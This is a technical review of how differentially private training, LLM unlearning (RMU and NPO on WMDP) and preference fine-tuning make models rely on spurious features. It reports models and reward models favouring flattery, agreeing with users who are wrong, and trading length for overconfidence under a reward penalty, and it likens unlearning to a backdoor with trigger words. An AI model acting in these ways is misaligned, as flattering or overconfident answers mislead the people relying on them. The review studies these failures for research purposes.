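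Zhao and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the clipping limit. They tuned each method separately and tested it on a version of MNIST with few 8s and on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The minimum raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points compared with adaptive clipping without a minimum, and by 5 points compared with a constant limit. All classes in Fashion MNIST are equally common, and the hardest are similar garments such as shirts, coats and pullovers, so clipping can lower accuracy on classes that are hard to tell apart even if they are not rare.

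A smaller gap between groups is not always an improvement. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy at a Price*, tested a very wide range of noise levels and found that as noise increased, the gap first grew, then shrank towards zero because the models were close to guessing for every group.

They also found that a lower clipping limit delayed the growth of the gap, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues rescaled the clipped gradients so that a lower limit did not shorten the steps. In standard DP-SGD, a lower limit reduces both the steps and the noise in them.

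### Reliance on spurious features

In most of these studies, the features that private training suppressed were genuine signs of the correct class. Private models might also rely more on spurious features, and the Waterbirds dataset illustrates why. In its usual training set, 95% of images have matching backgrounds and 5% have mismatched ones, the same ratio as the common and rare features in the worked example. Once a network has learned to use the background, it classifies the matching images correctly, and their gradients become small. Most of the gradient that pushes the network to use the bird instead then comes from the mismatched images, whose influence DP-SGD limits.

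However, the bird appears in every image, so it is not a rare feature. Kirichenko and colleagues' network learned to recognise birds even though every background in its training set matched the bird. Private training might therefore still teach a network to recognise birds. If the background were the weaker of the two features, the noise could even reduce the network's reliance on it.

Zhang, Pang and Mauw provide indirect evidence on the mismatched images. They attacked ordinary networks to find out which images had been in the training set. At a false alarm rate of about 3%, the attack identified 31% of the training images in the most exposed group, where the spurious correlation is broken, and only 3% in a group where it holds. Ordinary networks evidently memorise many of the mismatched images, which is the kind of learning that differential privacy restricts.

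However, a network's reliance on backgrounds can evidently change without any reduction in its memorisation of these images. When the researchers used two methods that reduce the effect of spurious correlations, accuracy on the worst group improved, but the attack worked as well as before. Reducing memorisation therefore need not change the network's reliance on backgrounds either.

The accuracy figures do not show whether private training increases reliance on spurious features, because low accuracy on mismatched images could mean that a network relies on the background or that it has not learned to recognise birds. Esipova and colleagues' test on CelebA has a similar limitation. Glasses appear in 12% of the images of men but only 2% of those of women, so they are a spurious sign of gender. If private training increased reliance on glasses, the network should mistake more women with glasses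 for men, but the reported accuracy combines men and women.

None of these experiments compared how often private and ordinary models changed their answers when only a spurious feature changed. Such a test could show the same birds on different backgrounds to networks trained with and without DP-SGD, using several random seeds for each. It would also need to vary clipping and noise separately, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the two together did far more damage than either alone.

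## Unlearning and the words in the forget set

Differentially private training weakens rare features as a side effect, whereas unlearning weakens selected knowledge on purpose. For unlearning to work, the model has to distinguish inputs that involve that knowledge from all others. Experiments suggest that models do this partly by reacting to individual words, so they may get a harmless question wrong because it mentions a virus.

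### Two ways to make a model forget

Much of this research uses WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions serve as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. After successful unlearning, a model should score no better on them than it would by guessing (25%), but it should still score as well as before on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both the questions and an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).

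RMU changes the activations at one layer of the network. For each token (a word or part of a word), let $z_\theta$ be the activation in the model being trained and $z_0$ the activation in a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert z_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert z_\theta - z_0\rVert^2,$$

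where $u$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. Every token of a forget text therefore has the same meaningless target, $c\,u$.

The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a related method on the language model Zephyr-7B. With one fixed vector, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, the model failed to unlearn, because successive updates pulled the activations in conflicting directions.

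The other family works on the model's outputs instead of its activations, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derived its main method, NPO, from DPO by treating each forget text as a rejected response and dropping the term for the preferred one. Let $r = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a forget text in the new model divided by its probability in the original. The loss is

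$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big].$$

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero. The older method of gradient ascent lowers the log probability of forget texts, which has no lower limit, so training can continue until the model is useless. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to this lower bound.

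Differentiating the loss shows how NPO slows down. Each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, $w$ is about 0.002 once the model gives each token of a 500-token passage about 13% less probability than before.

NPO applies the same weight to the whole passage, so it lowers the probability of common words along with technical terms. Developers add a retain term that keeps the output probabilities on other texts near their old values. This term measures the difference by either the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, or the mean squared error (MSE) of the log probabilities.

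### Why one word may be enough

Neither the forget loss nor the retain loss depends on which part of a forget text is dangerous, so a model could either learn to recognise hazardous questions or react to words that are common in the forget set and rare in the retain set. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of problem underspecified.

The usual training data makes unlearning more likely to depend on the words in the forget set. The biology forget set consists of research papers, while the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The WMDP project had also collected general biology papers to use as a retain set, but an early version of its method worked better when the retain texts had clearly different content, because the model then did not relearn what it was supposed to forget. As a result, training includes few examples in which a technical term appears and the model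 should behave normally. It includes none for the name "SARS-CoV-2", because Wikitext dates from 2016 and the virus was named in 2020.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a token's activation depended only on the token itself, and that the token had frequency $p$ in the forget set and $q$ in the retain set. RMU's loss would then be lowest at

$$z_\theta = (1 - s)\,z_0 + s\,c\,u, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha_f\, p}{\alpha_f\, p + \alpha_r\, q}.$$

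The share $s$ is how far the activation moves from its old value towards the random target. The table uses a forget weight of 1 and a retain weight of 1,200.

| Frequency of the token in the forget set | Shift towards the random target |
|---|---|
| Same as in the retain set | 0.08% |
| 100 times as high | 7.7% |
| 10,000 times as high | 89% |
| Token absent from the retain set | 100% |

The activation for a word like "the" would barely change, but a virus name that never occurs in the retain set would lose its old activation entirely, whatever the question. Real networks also use context, so they could learn to treat a word differently in dangerous and harmless passages, but little in the training data would teach them to. RMU usually changes only a few early layers, where recognising a word is probably easier than identifying what a question is about.

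Some newer methods try to remove less. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises existing methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features they represent, and proposes a more selective version of RMU. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) removes only the information in an activation about the next token. It proves that its forget loss is small whenever RMU's is, so moving every token's activation to one point is enough for this kind of forgetting but not required.

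### A virus name in a harmless question

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) first showed in *Position* that an unlearned model can fail on harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. They replaced one wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", leaving out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the virus might have been a correct answer. The change should make a question slightly easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did generally improve. After the model was trained with RMU, the same change reduced its accuracy by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. A variant of RMU with additional adversarial training did even worse.

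They argued that the usual tests miss such failures because the tests measure forgetting and retaining on separate questions, so a method can succeed by sorting questions into two groups. One method, ECO, did this explicitly by using a classifier to select which questions to disrupt. The classifier appeared to work perfectly on WMDP, but it had learned to detect the word "college" in a heading that the testing software added to many of the harmless questions. Without the heading, its accuracy was only 37%.

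Dang and colleagues call the missing property retain-robustness, which is the ability of an unlearning method to preserve a model's general knowledge when a harmless question inadvertently contains tokens from the forget set. In such cases, the user isn't trying to attack the model, and the question isn't closely related to the forgotten subject.

One of their examples asks what happens when something presses on the facial nerve where it leaves the skull. The correct answer, paralysis of the facial muscles, stays, and the virus name replaces one of the three wrong answers. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy on such questions after nine versions of unlearning. Adaptive RMU scales the random target according to the length of the original activation, and RSV adds a random vector to that activation instead of replacing it. SimNPO is a version of NPO whose forget loss doesn't use a frozen model.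 DPO here trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know".

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the virus name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| RSV | 28.4% | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| NPO + KL | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| NPO + MSE | 26.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| SimNPO + KL | 26.8% | 55.9% | 33.3% |
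| SimNPO + MSE | 27.1% | 55.9% | 31.2% |
| DPO + KL | 27.1% | 53.7% | 40.8% |
| DPO + MSE | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% |

On ordinary MMLU questions, unlearning lowered accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Adding the virus name lowered the unlearned models' accuracy by a further 8 to 29 points but raised the original model's by 1.4. This comparison comes close to measuring a reliance shift directly, but we can't tell from accuracy how many individual answers changed, or whether the models chose the virus name or guessed.

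In this table, methods like RMU are more robust on average than those based on preference optimisation, at 46.5% against 33.8%. Dang and colleagues concluded that they are consistently more robust, but NPO with MSE did about as well as Adaptive RMU, and on Mistral-7B, another language model, NPO with KL scored higher than RMU, at 31.4% against 27.2%. The settings matter too. Thaker and colleagues' version of RMU fell much further than the one in the table, although both started from Zephyr-7B.

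Some of the damage may not be specific to words from the forget set. Dang and colleagues also tested the models on questions with deliberate misspellings and other small changes to letters. In one test, the original model scored 39.6%, RMU 38.2% and DPO with MSE 28.4%. DPO with MSE, which had the largest loss in the table, therefore seems to have become more fragile in general. RMU lost little from misspellings and much more from the virus name.

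The test is somewhat artificial, because people rarely put a virus name among the answers to an anatomy question. Questions in neighbouring subjects are a more natural case. Thaker and colleagues reproduce results from the WMDP researchers in which RMU lowered overall MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but lowered accuracy on virology from 52.4% to 25.9% and on computer security from 65% to 45%. The overall figure barely reflects these losses because it averages 57 subjects. Some of the loss may be intended, since these two subjects overlap with the hazardous material.

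### An accidental backdoor

In a backdoor attack, someone plants training examples that always pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with an output the attacker chose. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning creates a backdoor by accident. The forget set corresponds to the planted examples, its tokens to the triggers, and RMU's random target to the chosen output. The model fails on hazardous questions because they are full of triggers, and it may also fail on a harmless question that contains only one.

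On this account, unlearning hides knowledge more than it erases it. Unlearned knowledge can often return, which supports this view. *The WMDP Benchmark* had presented evidence that the early version of its method did more than mask knowledge. Probes trained on the unlearned models' activations could barely answer the WMDP questions. But the hazardous questions themselves produced those activations. If the words in those questions trigger the disturbance, a probe will fail even when the knowledge is still stored elsewhere in the network.

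To find out which words lower accuracy most, Dang and colleagues took two-word phrases from the forget set and measured how similar each was in meaning to the document it came from. They then inserted the phrases into MMLU questions. Phrases closer in meaning to their documents lowered the unlearned models' accuracy more, so it is unlikely that just any odd answer option would explain the drop.

The result would also follow if the words were ordinary spurious features, so the comparison to backdoors is not needed to explain it. The comparison is most useful for RMU, where training ties the words to one particular target. It also fits the finding that a method related to RMU fails to unlearn when its random vector keeps changing, just as an attacker who changed the chosen output at every step would fail to plant a backdoor. NPO has no such target. Dang and colleagues link the two families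 by arguing that random noise in the activations raises the loss on forget texts, as NPO does. But their argument assumes the noise averages to zero, whereas RMU's vector is fixed.

### How the disturbance reaches the answer

Dang and colleagues' first theorem describes how a trigger word affects a model's output. Let $z$ be the activation for a harmless question and $z + \epsilon$ the activation when the question contains a word from the forget set. They assume that $\epsilon$ is small and random, with a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \eta I)$. The output then changes by

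$$\Delta \approx J^{\top}\epsilon, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^{\top} J),$$

where the Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The proof replaces the later layers with their best linear approximation near $z$, and a linear function of normally distributed noise is also normally distributed.

For instance, suppose a model's score for the correct answer is 1 point above its score for a wrong one, and the gradient of this difference has length 2. If $\eta = 0.25$, the difference has a standard deviation of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one about 16% of the time. If $\eta = 1$, the standard deviation is 2, and this happens about 31% of the time.

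The theorem suggests that a larger $c$ in RMU should make a model less robust, because it moves the words of the forget set further. Dang and colleagues confirmed this by varying $c$ and measuring accuracy on questions with the virus name. This gives developers a reason to apply RMU at an early layer, since deeper layers need a larger $c$ for effective unlearning.

However, the theorem doesn't prove that unlearning reduces robustness. The same formula would apply to the original model, because adding a word to a question changes any language model's activations. Unlearning does harm only if it increases $\eta$ or $J$, and the evidence for that comes from the accuracy tests. The assumption of random noise is questionable for RMU, which moves the words' activations in a fixed direction. Dang and colleagues checked the assumption by plotting the changes in activations along the two directions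 in which they varied most. The changes looked roughly normal and centred near zero, but the plot didn't cover the layer's thousands of other directions.

### Adding noise to the retain set

As a remedy, Dang and colleagues propose random noise augmentation. During unlearning, they add a small random vector $\delta$ to the frozen model's activations on retain texts, and train the new model to match the result. For RMU, the retain term becomes

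$$\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert z_\theta - (z_0 + \delta)\rVert^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I).$$

For NPO, the noise passes through the frozen model's remaining layers and changes the output probabilities the new model has to match. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to the disturbance a trigger word causes.

The noise raised accuracy on questions with the virus name for all nine methods. The gain was 5 points for RMU (from 47.3% to 52.3%), 19 for NPO with KL (from 29.4% to 48.0%) and 31 for DPO with MSE (from 24.9% to 56.0%), but only 3 for NPO with MSE. None of the methods reached the original model's 59.8%. Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions changed by less than a point. The noise also raised accuracy by 13 to 22 points on two other models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

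Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, gave less consistent results than noise. Weight decay lowered accuracy for four of the nine methods. Dropout raised NPO with MSE to 58.7%, but only because the model had hardly forgotten anything and still scored 51.9% on WMDP. The comparison favours noise because the researchers tried many noise levels and reported the best, but used only one setting each for weight decay and dropout.

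The remedy also has drawbacks. Accuracy on WMDP rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points on Zephyr-7B and by up to 5.3 points on Llama-3-8B, so the models forgot slightly less. The forgetting was also less durable. Too much noise lowered accuracy again, and searching for the right level would take a lot of compute for very large models. The noise didn't help when unlearning was far too weak or too strong to begin with.

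The noise also did little to help RMU when the inserted phrase was longer. With eight-word phrases, RMU's accuracy was 44.6% without the noise and 42.8% with it, while the accuracy of DPO with MSE rose from 29.1% to 54.0%.

It is unclear why the noise works. For RMU, averaging the new retain term over $\delta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\lVert z_\theta - z_0 - \delta\rVert^2 = \lVert z_\theta - z_0\rVert^2 + \nu d,$$

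where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The extra term doesn't depend on the model, so on average the noise leaves the direction of training unchanged. It only makes individual steps more random, which can still lead training to a different solution. Dang and colleagues' second theorem instead assumes that the finished model's activations contain the noise, but an ordinary network gives the same activations every time it reads the same question. Even under this assumption, the theorem puts the probability that the noise cancels a trigger word's effect at no more than one half.

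### Which words support an answer

The virus tests show what happens to harmless questions. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied questions about the forgotten material itself. They deleted one token at a time from a question and measured how much less likely the model's answer became:

$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\},\, y).$$

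Here $x$ is the question, $x_i$ one of its tokens and $y$ the answer. $LP$ is the log probability of the answer, averaged over its tokens. A positive $C$ means that the token supports the answer. The measure needs no access to a model's activations, only to its output probabilities. (Deleting a word can leave a strange question, one of several general problems with methods of this kind.)

The key words are the tokens with the largest positive values. Zhang and colleagues compared the key words for the original model's correct answer with those for the unlearned model's answer, whether or not it was correct. They counted the focus as preserved if the two sets had a cosine similarity above 0.5. For sets of $m$ and $n$ words with $k$ in common, this similarity is $k/\sqrt{mn}$. If the key words were "Harry" and "Potter" before unlearning and only "Harry" afterwards, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{2}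 \approx 0.71$, so the focus counts as preserved.

They tested six unlearning methods, including RMU and two versions of NPO, on three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The forget sets were BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and the biology part of WMDP. The table shows how often the original focus survived, averaged over the methods.

| Forget set | Model still answered correctly | Model no longer answered correctly |
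|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| WMDP | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The figure was lower for forgotten answers in all 18 combinations of method and forget set, but the difference varied widely. On news, the difference was 57.1 points for one version of NPO and 9.8 for RMU. On WMDP, it was under 10 points for every method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed answer options in WMDP make models depend less on the words in the question.

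They concluded that unlearning seems to work by disrupting the model's focus on the words that support the correct answer. This is compatible with the virus tests, because a word may stop supporting the correct answer to a question about the forgotten subject and still disturb the answer to an unrelated one.

They also looked at models that had unlearned too much and produced nonsense. In their example, the model ignored every word of the question "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", including "when" and "did". They attribute this to losses that penalise all the tokens of a forget text alike. In the simplified calculation for RMU, the same thing happens without a retain set, because $s$ is then 100% for every token.

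### Different answers have different key words

The comparison between retained and forgotten answers is seriously flawed because both sets of key words belong to the same answer only when the model still answers correctly. Different answers can depend on different words even in a model that has not changed.

In one question, Zhang and colleagues asked what pay rise health workers in Scotland accepted in 2023. The original model answered 6.5%, and the unlearned model answered 7%. The invented numbers below show how one unchanged model might treat the word "Scotland" in this question.

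| Answer | $LP$ with "Scotland" | $LP$ without it | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| 7% | −2.0 | −1.9 | −0.1 |

"Scotland" strongly supports the first answer but not the second. If other key words differed in the same way, the method would show a loss of focus even though the model had not changed. Some of the real answers differ far more than these two. When asked what term Israel used for an area it occupied in southern Lebanon, one unlearned model replied "17 March". The words that make a date likely are probably not the ones that make "the security zone" likely.

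The choice of thresholds may also have widened the gap. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds for key words by searching for the values that best separated correct from incorrect answers. This favours thresholds that make the difference look large, though it doesn't create a difference where none exists. The questions a model forgets may also differ in length or difficulty from those it retains.

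Even at face value, the figures show only a loose link between focus and forgetting. On news, the focus survived in about a third of the cases where the model no longer answered correctly. On WMDP, the focus changed in about three quarters of the cases where the model still answered correctly. Losing the focus is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a wrong answer, at least as this method measures focus.

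A better test would keep the answer fixed by computing $C(x_i, y)$ for the original correct answer in both models, even where the unlearned model no longer gives it, and checking whether the support from each word has fallen. Researchers could also compute the key words for the new, wrong answer in the original model. If these differed from the original key words as much as the unlearned model's key words do, the drop from 69.6% to 35.4% on news would reflect the change of answer, not a change in how the model uses the question.

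## Preference fine-tuning and the surface traits of preferred answers

Like the texts used for unlearning, preference data do not indicate which features matter. If preferred answers tend to be longer as well as more accurate, a model can lower its loss by favouring length. Researchers have repeatedly produced this effect in artificial tasks. Reward models show related biases on ordinary questions, though people share some of them.

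Most of the features in this section are traits of answers, such as length, lists or flattery. The answer is part of a reward model's input, so if the model relies on one of these traits, the trait affects the score it gives. A chatbot trained with DPO also scores answers, which follows from the derivation of the DPO loss.

### From comparisons to weights

RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a reward $r$ and people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

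$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The language model then has to earn a high average reward, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the starting version. Rafailov and colleagues began with the known solution to this problem and rearranged it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

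The term $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting the remaining expression to the comparisons gives the DPO loss. In effect, the trained model scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed which traits raise this score. They used a log-linear model, in which the log probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, minus a term that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Let $z$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and let $v$ be how far training has moved the weights. The DPO loss and its gradient are then

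$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, v \cdot z)\big], \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\, v \cdot z)\big)\, z\big].$$

At the start $v = 0$, so the factor in front of $z$ is 1/2 for every pair, and the first update moves the weights in the direction of $\mathbb{E}[z]$. Any trait that is more common among the chosen answers gains weight, even if nobody chose an answer because of it.

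Suppose that the chosen answer is more accurate (+1) in 60% of pairs and equally accurate (0) in the rest. It is longer (+1) in 80% of pairs and shorter (−1) in 20%. If the two traits vary independently, the invented dataset looks like this:

| Accuracy of the chosen answer | Length of the chosen answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Longer | 48% |
| Better | Shorter | 12% |
| Equal | Longer | 32% |
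| Equal | Shorter | 8% |

The average difference in accuracy is 0.6, and the average difference in length is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so the first update gives both traits the same weight. If one answer is more accurate and the other is longer, the updated model scores them equally.

Later updates affect the two weights differently. The rejected answer is never the more accurate one, so the accuracy weight can keep growing. Once it is large, the model already ranks the first two kinds of pair correctly, and only pairs with equal accuracy still affect the length weight. The longer answer is preferred in 80% of those pairs, so the length weight settles where $\sigma(\beta v_s) = 0.8$, which gives $v_s = \log 4/\beta \approx 1.39/\beta$. Length would then decide only between equally accurate answers. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, when the accuracy weight may still be small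 enough for a much longer answer to score higher than a more accurate one.

### Features that are easier to detect

A model can detect length easily, but it needs knowledge of the subject to judge accuracy. The example leaves out this difference, which an older experiment suggests is important. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. A target feature in the prompt determined whether the continuation should be positive or negative, and a spurious feature usually accompanied it. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward.

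The researchers measured how easily each feature could be extracted from the model before this training. They trained a probe to detect each one and computed the minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe to someone who already has the inputs. A short description means the probe learned the feature quickly.

When the target and spurious features always appeared together in training, models earned more reward on prompts that separated them if the target was relatively easy to extract. When the spurious feature sometimes appeared alone, models could learn to ignore it, but harder targets required more such examples. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, these examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. In the hardest task, having many of these examples also sharply reduced reward on prompts that contained both features.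 The researchers suggest that the model had learned to write negative reviews whatever the prompt.

These results make it plausible that preference training would favour length over accuracy, but they do not test it. The features were in the prompts rather than the answers, and Cruz and colleagues studied one pair at a time. They also discarded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature.

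### Does the training method matter?

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) examines whether preference fine-tuning is more prone to this problem than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, a related method that does not need paired answers. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, and planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of each dataset. For instance, correct answers to questions about a document might always contain an irrelevant date, or correct answers to maths problems might all lie between 1 and 5.

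In maths, DPO and KTO were more accurate than supervised fine-tuning at both levels, and their accuracy stayed similar or rose slightly as the pattern became more common. On several document tasks, supervised fine-tuning scored about 40–48%, against 30–34% for DPO and KTO. When the planted pattern was that every preferred answer said "no answer", accuracy fell steeply between the two levels. Accuracy also fell in most settings when preferred answers used a vocabulary of only three words. On two other instruction-following tasks, it was very low throughout.

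One method could score higher than another because it taught the task better, not because it relied less on the planted pattern. The change from 10% to 90% is more informative, but the study trained only one model for each combination of settings, 162 in total, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller changes. The study gives no reason to think preference training is generally worse than supervised training.

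### Length, lists and flattery in reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured reliance more directly. They tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each of five traits (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they had a language model write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that trait. Both versions were rewrites, so that the effects of rewriting would largely cancel out. Three people also compared each pair.

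The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. People may prefer lists too, so these figures alone do not show a fault. For lists, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in only 12.6% of pairs and chose the list about as often as people did, but for jargon and vagueness they disagreed with people in more than half of pairs.

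The general language models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did but still disagreed with them on 40.6% of the pairs, so similar overall rates can result from quite different choices. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency among the human judges, because there were only three opinions per pair.

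The reward models' training data contained some of the same tendencies. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Across the five traits, the average correlation between having more of a trait and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people judging the rewritten pairs.

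A further experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues supports the view that the data caused some of the bias. They trained the reward models further with added comparisons in which the rejected answer had more of the unwanted trait. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two traits that the models had not been choosing more often than people did. Always labelling a trait as bad can push its weight below zero, so that the model counts the trait against an answer.

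Another form of flattery is agreeing with a user who is wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggests an incorrect answer. When a model otherwise ranked the correct answer higher, the suggestion reversed that ranking in 12% to 58% of cases on one set of factual questions and 25% to 87% on multiple-choice maths. Removing an internal direction associated with agreement had mixed results. It cut one model's reversal rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on a set of varied tasks, but raised another's from 75.6% to 88.7% in maths.

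Correcting one trait can change others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a reward penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. The penalty very likely caused the changes in confidence and accuracy, because both stayed at their original levels without it and the researchers ran four seeds for each setting.

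They interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Part of the effect may simply come from the model dropping caveats to save words. Either way, the correction would have passed a test that measured only length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

### Why more data may not help

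In the worked example, collecting more comparisons does not remove the length weight. More pairs from the same source only give a better estimate of how often the longer of two equally accurate answers wins. Moya and colleagues prove a more general result by approximating the loss for small differences in score and finding the weights at which its average gradient is zero. For one core trait $c$ and one spurious trait $s$, their solution reduces to

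$$v_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{S_{cc}\,\mu_s - S_{cs}\,\mu_c}{S_{cc}S_{ss} - S_{cs}^2}, \qquad \mu_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i], \quad S_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j].$$

The spurious trait can gain weight in two ways. Chosen answers may have more of it on average ($\mu_s \neq 0$), or it may vary together with the core trait ($S_{cs} \neq 0$), in which case weight on the core trait carries over to the spurious one. By the theorem, if either condition holds, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero, meaning non-zero for all but special combinations of these quantities.

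In the example, $\mu_c = \mu_s = 0.6$, $S_{cc} = 0.6$, $S_{ss} = 1$ and $S_{cs} = 0.36$, so the formula gives a length weight of about $0.61/\beta$, compared with the exact value of $1.39/\beta$. The approximation is poor here because it requires $\beta\, v \cdot z$ to be much smaller than 1 for nearly all pairs, which stops being true as the weights grow.

If people's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly and depend only on core traits that the model can read perfectly, the two terms in the numerator cancel. With unlimited data, the length weight then goes to zero, even if the longer answer usually wins. Reliance on length persists only if length helps predict people's choices beyond what the model's core features already predict. This could happen because people like long answers, or because the model judges accuracy imperfectly and length gives it another clue.

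The first possibility conflicts with one of the theory's assumptions, that changing a spurious trait while keeping the core traits fixed would not change anyone's preference. The theory also assumes a log-linear model with fixed features that divide cleanly into core and spurious ones. For a finite dataset, it also assumes that the features and weights are bounded and that the data in deployment do not differ too much from the training data.

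To describe the consequences, Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall on new data into two parts. Let $J_Q$ measure performance on the new data, $\theta_Q$ the best weights for those data, $\theta_P$ the weights that unlimited training data would give, and $\hat\theta$ the weights after training on $n$ comparisons:

$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_P)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_P) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

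The estimation part shrinks as $n$ grows (apart from a small effect of regularisation), while the shift part stays the same. This division would hold for any distribution shift. The theory adds an explanation of why $\theta_P$ puts weight on spurious traits. Relying on such a trait does harm only if the trait's relation to quality changes in an unfavourable direction.

In simulations with small neural networks, Moya and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 128,000. Accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed at about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their experiments with language models all used 5,000 ordinary comparisons, so they do not test whether language models still rely on the spurious correlation when given more data.

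### Training on ties

If more of the same comparisons do not help, different ones might. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious trait. They pick the "winner" of each tie at random and train with the usual DPO loss. If $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, the loss of a tie, averaged over both possible labels, is

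$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Unlike comparisons in which a trait always loses, ties therefore pull its weight towards zero from either side. The random labels are essential, because always picking the same side would teach a new bias.

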